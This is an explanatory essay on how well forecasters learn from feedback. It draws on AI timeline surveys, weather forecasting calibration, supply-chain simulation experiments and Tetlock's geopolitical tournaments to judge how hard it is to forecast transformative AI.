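The predictions often differed by fifty years, so most of the dates must be badly wrong, though a few predictors could still have known better than the rest. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the predictor's career.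 Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected another popular suspicion, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions they could check, only 12 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. But they also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that expertise seemed to add nothing.

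### The misread spreadsheet column

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace, later the first author of the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found that the public spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded one way a person might have arrived at a prediction. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same split as in their paper. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction.

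The label seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The remaining predictions came from both non-experts and experts who had given reasons. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

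Grace didn't have time to reclassify everyone and repeat the analysis. But she had already sorted an edited version of the same data by people's backgrounds, and the groups looked fairly different. Armstrong then worked out how many of each group's predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and how many fell more than 75 years ahead:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
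| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong described the data as incredibly sparse, so the exact percentages mean little, but they don't support the claim that experts predict the same dates as everyone else. Even a correct comparison would not have measured accuracy, because two people can give the same date for reasons of very different quality. Most of the dates were also still in the future, so nobody could score them.

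The argument from Shanteau's list still holds because it did not depend on the spreadsheet. It gives a reason to expect poor predictions, but that is weaker evidence than scoring the predictions and finding them poor.

The clustering also remains, though it is less clear. More than a third of all the predictions were for AI in 10 to 25 years, even though the "others" didn't tend to predict that range. A forecast of twenty years could be right, but it can't be right every time if people repeat it each decade. The failed predictions, most of which date from before AI research slumped in the 1980s and 1990s, had clustered in much the same range.

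### Four questions about AI compared

Armstrong and Sotala looked only at dates for human-level AI. Waters and Gobet recommend analysing each task within a field separately, because a psychotherapist, for example, may get constant feedback during a session but seldom learn how a patient fares years later. Questions about AI differ at least as much:

| Question | Repetition | Speed of feedback | Clarity of outcome | Stability of the process | Teacher or method |
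|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score six months ahead | High: many tests, frequent new models | Six months | High, if the rules are fixed in advance | Moderate: trends hold for a while | Trend-fitting, and forecasters with scored records |
| A company's revenue a year ahead | High across companies | A year, with quarterly results on the way | High: published accounts | Moderate, but lower for young AI companies | Established training in financial analysis |
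| The year AI automates AI research | One event | Years or decades | Low without a careful definition | Low: automation may change the pace of research | Models that nobody has seen succeed |
| An AI catastrophe by 2100 | None that people can practise on | Up to 74 years | High for extinction, lower for lesser disasters | Low | General methods of risk analysis, untested on this |

Forecasters can realistically practise predicting benchmark scores and revenue, checking their forecasts against the results and learning from their errors. For automated research and catastrophe, they can practise parts of the reasoning but not the whole judgment.

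Benchmarks give the most feedback. A forecaster who predicts scores on twenty tests every six months gets forty results a year, and forecasters have been building up records on AI questions since 2020. But these results are not independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can beat the forecasts on all twenty tests at once. A standard formula converts n related results into the number of independent results that would reveal a forecaster's average error equally well, where r is the correlation between the errors:

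equivalent number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With twenty tests and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 20 / 6.7, or about three. The forecaster still learns something every six months, but much less than they would from twenty independent results.

Benchmarks also stop showing how much models are improving once scores get close to 100%. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem in shops. A manager who sells out of a product knows that demand was higher than expected, but not how much higher, and over time managers in this position underestimate demand. Someone who learned from benchmarks with scores near the maximum might underestimate AI progress for the same reason.

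Revenue forecasters get fewer results from each company, but they can practise on thousands of companies and decades of past accounts. They can also learn from experienced forecasters. But Larrick and Feiler warn that two similar questions can differ greatly in how predictable their answers are. Analysts can learn to value a company, but changes in its share price are close to random, because the price already reflects what investors know. Revenue doesn't have that problem, but an AI company whose sales multiply within a year has few precedents, so a forecaster trained on supermarkets and carmakers may do badly with it.

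Learning to predict the year AI automates AI research is much harder. Forecasters can define the event more clearly, for example by specifying how much progress would slow if all the human researchers stopped work. They can also track how long a task AI systems can complete, or how much of a laboratory's code they write. Forecasters can use these measures to estimate how much of the work AI has taken over, but not how long the rest will take. The last tenth might be as hard to automate as everything before it. Once AI does most of the research, the old trend may stop being a guide, because progress could speed up or run into a shortage of computing power.

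Forecasters of AI catastrophe would learn very little even if they lived to 2100 and no catastrophe had happened. Suppose one had put the chance of a catastrophe by then at 1% and another at 5%. They would have given the safe outcome chances of 99% and 95%, so it would favour the lower forecast by only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by five to one.

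## Weather forecasting, where daily outcomes build skill

A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain tomorrow learns within about a day whether it rained, and gets hundreds of such results a year. Few professions have stated so many probabilities and checked them so regularly, so weather forecasting is a good place to see what practice with regular feedback can do. But physics and computers have also helped weather forecasters a great deal, and it is hard to show how much of their success comes from practice.

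### From "chance of rain" to a percentage

In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the dispute that followed. Finley's figures covered 2,803 cases, only 51 of which involved a tornado. He was right in 96.6% of all cases, but someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2%.

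A score therefore means little until we compare it with the score of some very simple method. Meteorologists often use persistence, which means forecasting that tomorrow will be like today. They can then express a forecaster's skill as the share of the persistence forecast's penalty points that the forecaster avoids:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's penalty / persistence penalty)

If a persistence forecast gets 50 penalty points over a month and the forecaster gets 20, the forecaster's skill is 0.6. Measuring skill this way also makes comparisons between easy and hard months fairer, because changeable weather usually raises both penalties.

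A more basic problem with rain forecasts used to be that nobody could say exactly what they meant. Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* describes how forecasters at the Philadelphia weather office, to avoid criticism, too often said flatly that it would or would not rain, even when they couldn't know. When they hedged, they used words such as "chance", which meant 50% to some forecasters and less than 20% to others. A forecaster who says "a chance of rain" can't be shown to be wrong and can't learn much from the result.

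In 1965 the US weather service began to include a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. Some forecasters, including a group in Hartford, Connecticut, were already giving percentages before then, according to the statistician Robert Winkler and Murphy in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975). Some forecasters and members of the public resisted the change at first. But the programme gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to evaluate, as Murphy and Winkler explain in *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984).

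### How to read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows how closely a forecaster's percentages match how often it rains. To draw one, we take all the days when the forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain and calculate the share on which it rained. We do the same for 20%, 30% and so on. Each group of days becomes a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of rainy days on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

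Points that stray from the diagonal show what kind of mistake the forecaster is making. Suppose it rains on 25% of the days that got a 10% forecast and on 75% of the days that got a 90% forecast. The line through these points is flatter than the diagonal, which means the forecaster is overconfident. A steeper line means the forecaster is too cautious and could make forecasts closer to 0% and 100%. If every point lies above the diagonal, it rains more often than the forecaster says, whatever the forecast.

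The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point stands for, because points based on few forecasts move around by luck. If the true chance is p and there are n independent forecasts, the observed share will typically miss p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For forecasts of 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 14 percentage points with ten forecasts and about 1.4 points with a thousand. After ten forecasts, a well-calibrated person and a badly overconfident one can easily have the same calibration diagram. A weather forecaster can make enough forecasts to tell the two apart within a few years.

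In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reviewed results from the weather service's regular forecasts and from experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Their earlier paper, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), describes an experiment in Denver in which four experienced forecasters predicted the day's highest or lowest temperature. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing it, and the other two gave probabilities for ranges of a fixed width. If forecasters who choose their own ranges are well calibrated, about half of the 50% ranges and three quarters of the 75% ranges will contain the actual temperature.

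These studies are good evidence that people can attach accurate probabilities to uncertain events, but weaker evidence that they learned to do so through practice, because the forecasters were already doing the job when researchers examined their forecasts. We need to follow beginners to see whether practice improves their forecasts.

### How quickly students improve

The slides for *How long does it take to become a skillful forecaster?* cover students who took a forecasting course at the University of Washington between 1997 and 2007. The students forecast the next day's weather in Oklahoma City, Pittsburgh, Fargo and Seattle. They chose categories for cloud, wind and temperature, and gave percentages for rain and thunderstorms. The penalty for each percentage was its error divided by ten, then squared, so a student who gave a 70% chance of rain got 9 penalty points if it rained and 49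 if it stayed dry. (This is the Brier score multiplied by 100.) The teachers banned model output statistics (MOS), which turn a computer model's results into ready-made local forecasts.

The charts follow the students over about 33 forecasts, and the learning curve for rain was flat. The slides attribute this to the quality of the computer models of the atmosphere. That seems likely, since a beginner can read the model's rain forecast on the first day and will struggle to improve on it. But rain scores are also noisy, and some students might have improved too slowly for 33 forecasts to show it.

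Local knowledge, however, substantially improved short-term forecasts of clouds, wind and temperature. A large-scale model may not capture how a particular hill or stretch of water affects the weather nearby, which would explain the improvement. A student can learn these local effects by seeing them often enough.

One intensive course was enough for the best students, while most of the others would probably have benefited from more teaching or practice. Forecasting ability was only modestly correlated with exam results (about 0.4), which accounted for about 16% of the variance in forecasting scores. So even in a field with well-established theory, knowing the theory and forecasting well are partly separate abilities.

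Beginners with less background also improved quickly and then stopped. About 200 students, most of them specialising in other subjects, take an introductory meteorology course at Iowa State University each spring and must make at least 25 forecasts. They predict numbers and answer questions about what drives the weather, such as whether the wind is bringing in warmer or colder air. *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* found that their skill improved only over the first 10 to 15 days on which they made forecasts.

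The students may have plateaued because they had learned everything they could without a deeper understanding of the atmosphere, or because they lost interest once they could get an acceptable mark. Nobody gave them exercises aimed at their particular weaknesses for the rest of the term, as a violin teacher would. The two courses suggest that ordinary forecasting practice can bring its first benefits within weeks, but they provide much less evidence about what someone gains between the hundredth forecast and the ten-thousandth.

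### Practice, physics and computers

Professional forecasters see the weather every day, but they also have a physical theory of the atmosphere, observations from a wide area and computer models, and the weather is fairly predictable a day ahead. Any of these could explain their good record. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, partly separates these explanations.

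The forecasters in that study were highly accurate and agreed closely with each other, unlike experts in many other studies of judgment. They did better than a forecasting model in regular use, but only about as well as a linear regression, which gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. The predictability of the task was an excellent guide to the accuracy of the forecasts. Stewart and colleagues also attribute the accuracy to high-quality information and guidance from computer models.

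Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, so the subject of a forecast was a better guide to its likely accuracy than who made it. Practice might still explain why the forecasters were all good, but if they all had plenty of it, it couldn't explain why some were better than others. To find out whether practice made them good, researchers would have to compare them with people who had the same charts and education but never learned how their forecasts turned out.

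Even a successful regression depends on feedback, because its weights come from past cases in which somebody recorded both the signs and the weather that followed. In 1970 the US weather service replaced one of the products that its staff had prepared by judgment with a statistical one, which also depended on years of recorded weather.

Over longer periods, better tools probably matter more than individual practice. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that temperature and rain forecasts improved gradually over those five years, at both local offices and the national centre. Staff who already had years of daily feedback would have little reason to improve together unless something else, such as the computer models or the data, was also changing. However, it is difficult to separate the forecasters' contribution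 from the computer's, because forecasters look at the computer's forecast before they make their own.

The most likely explanation is that physics and computers provide most of the information about tomorrow's weather, and forecasters learn from feedback what probabilities to assign.

Suppose a chart shows a front arriving at noon. A forecaster who has seen 50 similar charts, 35 of which were followed by rain, has good reason to say 70%. If the same forecaster had never found out whether it rained, they might still pick out the wetter days but give them all a 95% chance of rain. Without the chart, even the most practised forecaster would have to use how often it rains at that time of year. Weather forecasters are in much the same position when asked about rain on a particular date next year. They can give a calibrated answer from the long-run average, but it is no better than the answer of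 anyone else with the same records.

Forecasters of transformative AI don't have a useful long-run average, since Karnofsky counted only two comparable transitions in roughly 10,000 years. They also have no equivalent of the physics meteorologists use to predict how today's air will move. Practice on AI questions that resolve soon might teach them not to say 95% when they should say 70%, but it can't supply the missing information.

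### Whether calibration carries over

From all this feedback, weather forecasters seem to learn to recognise a 70% chance of rain, but not to tell when they are 70% sure about other subjects. The psychologist Gideon Keren found that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions.

Experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are also well calibrated in their own fields, and they find out quickly whether they were right. People can therefore learn calibration outside weather forecasting, but they may have to learn it again for each kind of question. The University of Washington students' gains from local knowledge suggest that skill in weather forecasting is also partly specific to a place, since knowing how the wind behaves around Seattle is little help in forecasting for Fargo.

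Forecasting rain is very different from answering general knowledge questions, however. Somebody who practises forecasting next year's AI systems and then forecasts when AI will automate research at least stays with the same technology, and tournament trials with geopolitical forecasters test whether training helps across more closely related questions. Keren's result is a good reason not to assume that calibration will carry over, but it doesn't measure how much carries over between more similar subjects.

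### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting can also be used to test how a well-trained forecaster handles events more extreme than any it has learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They trained one version on the full global record from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same record without tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic) in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale. They then tested both versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

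The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather in general. But the version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It failed to extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that lacked strong storms in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that region, so they had apparently learned something useful from strong storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the data include each storm's location, and the model could have tied what it learned to one place.

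AI models now produce some of the best hurricane forecasts. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. According to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026), in the 2026 season up to 6 September the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

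This record doesn't conflict with the FourCastNet experiment. DeepMind's model is a different system, and its developers didn't remove the strongest storms from its training data. A season's average also mostly reflects storms that resemble earlier ones. The model may forecast a storm stronger than any on record well, but a good average can't establish that, just as FourCastNet's accuracy on ordinary weather didn't show which version would fail.

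The same could be true of people who forecast AI. Two forecasters might have equally good records on benchmark scores and company revenue, even if only one has any idea what happens once AI does most AI research. People are not neural networks, though, and can reason from theory about cases nobody has seen. Meteorologists can do this for an unprecedented storm because they expect air and water to obey the same laws in it. Forecasters of transformative AI have theories about economic growth and research, but they disagree about which would still apply.

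The result from other oceans is more encouraging. If AI automates some fields of research years before others, forecasters could study the early fields and use what they learn to forecast the later ones, much as FourCastNet used Pacific storms to forecast Atlantic ones. That might help with questions such as how long it takes to go from a first impressive result to routine use. It would help less with the effects of automating AI research itself, because that could change the pace of progress in every other field at once, and forecasters have no earlier case to study.

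## Laboratory experiments on learning when feedback is late

Meteorologists soon find out whether their forecasts were right, and the forecasts don't affect the weather. Learning is harder for managers and fire chiefs, because their decisions take a while to work and also change the situation they face next. Researchers have tested how well people learn under these conditions by having them manage simulated companies, markets and forest fires. Most participants did badly, and practice often helped less than the researchers had hoped.

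### Stocks, flows and delays

Researchers call a system dynamic if it keeps changing, partly because of what people do to it. Such systems contain stocks, which are amounts that build up or run down, like water in a bath, and flows, which are the rates at which things enter or leave a stock:

stock now = stock at the start + everything that has flowed in − everything that has flowed out

People can usually change a stock only through the flows into and out of it, and often only after a delay. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner. "Keep hitting until the nail is flush" works because each blow has an immediate effect. But a diner who followed the rule "keep ordering until you are full" would order another meal every time the waiter passed. To avoid ordering too much, the diner has to remember the food that is already on its way, which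 Sterman calls the supply line.

"Feedback" has a broader meaning in this research than in research on practice. It includes both news of how people's actions turned out and the effects of those actions on their later circumstances. For example, a company that produces more may push down the price of its product, and then has to decide how much to produce at the lower price.

### The beer distribution game

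Sterman, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied these problems with a board game about supplying beer. Four players each run one business, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. They pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe. Only the retailer sees what customers order, and the players may not discuss strategy. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on.

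Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The average team spent $2,028, while simulated players following a simple ordering rule would have spent $204. As stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, until factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. When the beer arrived, stocks piled up and orders collapsed.

The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates how badly people played. Sterman had searched for the version of the rule that gave the lowest costs in this particular game, so the simulated players benefited from hindsight. But the way people went wrong was very consistent. Sterman described their orders with a formula:

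orders = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

Here a is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to correct each week, and b is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The formula explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders on average, and b averaged only 0.34. One factory manager, with an a of 0.65 and a b of zero, ordered about two thirds of the missing beer three weeks running before any of it arrived, for a total of roughly twice the amount needed. Another manager, who counted all the beer on order, smoothed out the swings in the distributor's orders.

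After the game, Sterman asked players to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought a better forecast of demand would have improved their results, but even a perfect forecast would not have stopped a player who forgot the beer already on order from ordering too much. More experience may not help people who blame the wrong cause, since they will try to improve the wrong skill.

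Players still go wrong when they have much better information. Dogan and Sterman analysed games in which all the players knew in advance that customers would buy four cases every week, and orders still swung up and down. Croson and Donohue (2006) also found, in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, that the swings grew along the supply chain when everyone knew the range of likely demand. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an earlier experiment in which people working alone managed investment in a simulated economy. They had full information and no time limit, and they too produced large cycles.

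These results led some researchers to doubt that people can learn to manage such systems. But Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran two experiments with the beer game and found that repeated practice significantly improved performance. Many studies had tested people only once, which reveals little about what they could learn.

### Five attempts at launching a product

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) asked 122 MIT students, most of them studying management, to launch the same kind of product five times to see what people learn from repeated attempts. In each simulated market, students set a price and a production capacity target every quarter for almost ten simulated years. New capacity took about a year to arrive on average. Sales grew quickly as satisfied customers told other people about the product, then fell to the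 level of replacements once most potential customers had bought one.

One student's log shows how hard this was to anticipate. In the seventh quarter, the student decided to build capacity to 500,000 units "and vow never to add", then made the same vow at a million and again at 1.5 million. Sales fell soon after the student raised the target to five million, and the student ended the log by writing "This was humiliating."

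Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those of a simple rule that extrapolated the latest growth in sales and added a fixed margin to costs. Students earned an average of 13% of the rule's profit on their first attempt and 63% on their fifth. The rule earned more than the student in 492 of the 565 comparisons, though Paich and Sterman had tuned it to do well across these same markets.

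The improvement came mostly from learning roughly how large the market would become. With each attempt, students relied more on that knowledge and less on current sales. When sales rose by 10%, they raised their capacity targets by about 5% on the first attempt but only about 3% on the fifth. Paich and Sterman found no sign that students improved most in the markets with the strongest word of mouth and the fewest replacement sales, as they should have if they had come to understand booms and busts. The study could have missed a modest gain, because it had only about 23 results per market per attempt.

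Apart from the delay, students had good conditions for learning. They saw accurate results after every decision, could graph the whole history, had ten days to complete the task and earned bonus points for profit. Prompt reports did not solve the problem of late feedback, because the decisions took so long to have their full effect. Knowing the size of the market helped only because the size was similar every time.

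### Late reports and side effects

In other experiments, participants receive reports late. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose work includes *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (1989), had participants send firefighting units to simulated forest fires. When a report is late, the fire has already spread further than the map shows, so a participant who sends just enough units for the fire on the map will send too few. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, include Brehmer's research among the studies in which delays made people's decisions worse.

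The evidence on how much the length of a delay matters is less consistent. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to keep a stock at the right level while their own actions changed the disturbance they were trying to correct. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and how long it took to appear. People did worse when the side effect was stronger, whether it worked for or against the original change, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay made a difference. Rahmandad and colleagues include a later experiment on delays and side effects, by Diehl and Sterman (1995), among those that found delays harmful.

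### Crediting the wrong decision

Delayed feedback is especially hard to learn from if people misjudge the delay. Suppose a factory manager divides workers' time between production, maintenance and improving the production process. Extra time on production raises output almost at once, maintenance takes longer to raise it, and improvements take longer still. If maintenance takes ten weeks to affect output but the manager thinks it takes two, the manager will link today's output to the maintenance done two weeks ago instead of ten.

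*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) simulated four kinds of learner facing a problem like this. The simplest repeated whatever had recently worked. The most sophisticated knew the correct form of the equation linking the activities to the results and only had to estimate the numbers in it. All four reliably found the best way to divide the resources when they judged the delays correctly. When they misjudged the delays, they learned much more slowly, and in many cases kept switching between options or settled on a poor one. Because the learners were computer programs, the study doesn't measure how often people misjudge delays, but it shows that intelligence and good statistical methods don't necessarily correct the mistake.

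The idea came partly from research inside a manufacturing company. Managers there had pressed employees to work harder and cut back on maintenance. Output rose straight away and the damage appeared later, so the managers concluded that pressure worked and that their employees were lazy. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* describes two experiments in which people ran a simulated service firm, and also links delays to poor choices of strategy.

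An AI forecaster could make the same mistake without managing anything. If new research ideas take two years to affect the best models but the forecaster thinks they take six months, the forecaster will credit this year's progress to the wrong ideas. That might do little harm while research continues at a steady pace. After a sudden burst of research, however, the forecaster would expect results within months, see none, and perhaps conclude, a year before the results arrive, that research no longer improves the models.

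### Exponential growth and out-of-date impressions

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each period. People tend to underestimate such growth, even when they can see all the figures. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria proposed that people extend a series at a constant rate that is far too low. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, their model describes people's answers well. If a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people act as if it multiplies by about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2.

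For a quantity that doubles at each step, a β of 0.2 means that people expect growth of only about 15% a step. After five steps, they expect the quantity to have doubled, when it is actually 32 times as large. People also underestimate how much long-term savings will grow, which *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019) attributes to a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear.

The paper on time series found that a longer history doesn't correct the error. How the figures are presented matters more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better when the same process was shown as a falling series. For computing power, that could mean showing the price of a fixed amount instead of the amount a dollar buys. Even with a falling series, only about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers gave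 statistically correct answers.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a position or named a number. A logarithmic axis, which turns exponential growth into a straight line by giving each doubling the same distance, reduced the error.

However, low estimates are not always mistakes. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most real exponential growth runs into limits, so a model in which it levels off may be better in the long run. Participants in the laboratory were wrong because the researchers had decided that exponential growth would continue. AI forecasters disagree about whether current trends will continue, so a forecast of slower progress is evidence of this bias only if the forecaster meant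 to continue the trend.

People can also underestimate the present level of something that grows quickly, because their impression of it is out of date. The size of the error depends on the age of the impression and the time the quantity takes to double:

true level / remembered level = 2^(age of impression / doubling time)

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and somebody's sense of it is six months old. It has doubled one and a half times since then, so their estimate is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Other combinations give the following factors:

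| Doubling time | Impression 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

The two errors can also combine. Say the remembered level is 100 and the quantity doubles every four months. The true level is now about 283, and in a year it will be about 2,260. Someone who knows the doubling time but thinks 100 is the current level will forecast 800. Someone who also underestimates growth as much as people did in the laboratory (a β of 0.2) will forecast about 150.

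A spreadsheet can do the extrapolation, but it can correct an out-of-date starting point only if the forecaster knows how old their information is. In the autumn, people may still judge AI by a system they last used in the spring. They could learn from experience to multiply their impressions by 2.8, which would work as long as the doubling time stayed at four months. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month-old impression would be too low by a factor of eight, and the learned correction would raise it to only about a third of the true level.

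### What helped people learn

In the simulations, information about how the system works seems to have helped people more than further results did. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback (information about how the parts of a task are related and how the person is using them) did best, followed by those who received feedforward (guidance in advance). The paper also reports that in earlier studies of such tasks, telling people only about outcomes had not improved their performance.

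When Sterman replaced the beer-game players with formulas fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by about 5%, because the formulas didn't change orders erratically from week to week. The formulas still reproduced the players' mistakes, including any tendency to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received. Players could have saved much more by keeping track of that beer.

The evidence on whether better displays help is mixed. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants knew that the task was complex but could not cope with it under either of the two formats tested. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of this research, describes most findings about interfaces and decision aids as still controversial. Logarithmic axes help people read a growing series, but they don't show what is driving the growth or when it will stop.

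For AI forecasters, the closest equivalent of counting the beer on order may be a list of developments that have begun but not yet had their effect, such as data centres under construction, models in training and products that few companies have adopted. None of these experiments tested such a list on AI forecasts. But it addresses a mistake that people made in several of them, and a forecaster can check within a year or two whether the listed developments had the expected effects.

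### Forecasting a system that other people control

Most participants in these experiments were trying to control a system, whereas most AI forecasters only watch one. Players lost money partly by ordering too much beer, a mistake forecasters don't make, so the size of those losses is weak evidence of how inaccurate AI forecasts will be. But a player can also test the system by ordering ten extra cases, while a forecaster has to wait for somebody else to change something.

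People who run AI companies are more like the players. They have to order chips and buildings well before they know how much demand there will be, much as Paich and Sterman's students had to, and their competitors are making similar plans. An outside forecaster therefore has to predict their mistakes as well as the technology. Teams in the beer game behaved so alike that someone who had watched a few earlier games would have expected a shortage followed by a glut, while someone who knew only that customers wanted eight cases a week would have expected a calm market. AI forecasters could study earlier investment booms in the same way.

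Laboratory participants could also start the simulation again. Paich and Sterman's students went through about 50 simulated years in five attempts, and still seem to have learned more about the size of the market than about what drove it. AI forecasters haven't seen even one transformation from beginning to end. They have some advantages over the students, including years to think, colleagues who criticise their reasoning, and formal models in which they can represent delays explicitly. These should help them avoid mistakes such as forgetting what is already under way, but they can't use a model to find out how long a delay is if nobody has observed it yet.

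Forecasts can also change what happens, after a delay, as when governments act on a warning. If a widely believed forecast of rapid progress attracted investment, the forecaster might see progress speed up a year or two later and credit the technology, as the beer-game players blamed their customers. One person's forecast on a website probably has no noticeable effect. The risk of this mistake is greater with forecasts that company leaders and ministers use. The people who make those forecasts would need to record who acted on them, and when, before they could learn much from whether they came true.

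## Training trials in forecasting tournaments

Researchers can't rerun an election the way they can restart a simulated market. To test whether people can learn to forecast real politics, they have to collect thousands of forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and compare people who trained with people who didn't. Psychologists led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did this between 2011 and 2015, and found that about an hour of training made forecasts somewhat more accurate for months. Tetlock had already spent two decades recording how well political experts forecast without such training.

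### The record of untrained experts

Tetlock published that record in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) that it covered 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts. According to notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, people rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. This is probably why Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts only about 28,000 predictions.

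The experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields, and neither group did well against simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue". Tetlock also distinguished "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas. On a scale where higher is better, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores of −0.025 for hedgehogs, −0.01 for random guessing, 0.015 for foxes, 0.035 for cautious extrapolation and 0.07 for the best statistical models.

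In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion many readers drew from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. They add that the book had no data on whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead. Kahneman and Klein cited the book for their view that long-term political forecasts have almost no validity, but that view goes well beyond its data.

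### Forecasters assigned to training at random

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. Tetlock and Mellers's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. It randomly assigned them to probability training, scenario training or no training, and also to one of four ways of forecasting: alone, alone but seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, in a team, or by trading in a prediction market.

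Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for a comparison class (a set of similar past events), average several estimates, extend trends where that made sense, and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and make sure their probabilities added up. Later versions combined the two and added advice on politics, but still took no more than an hour.

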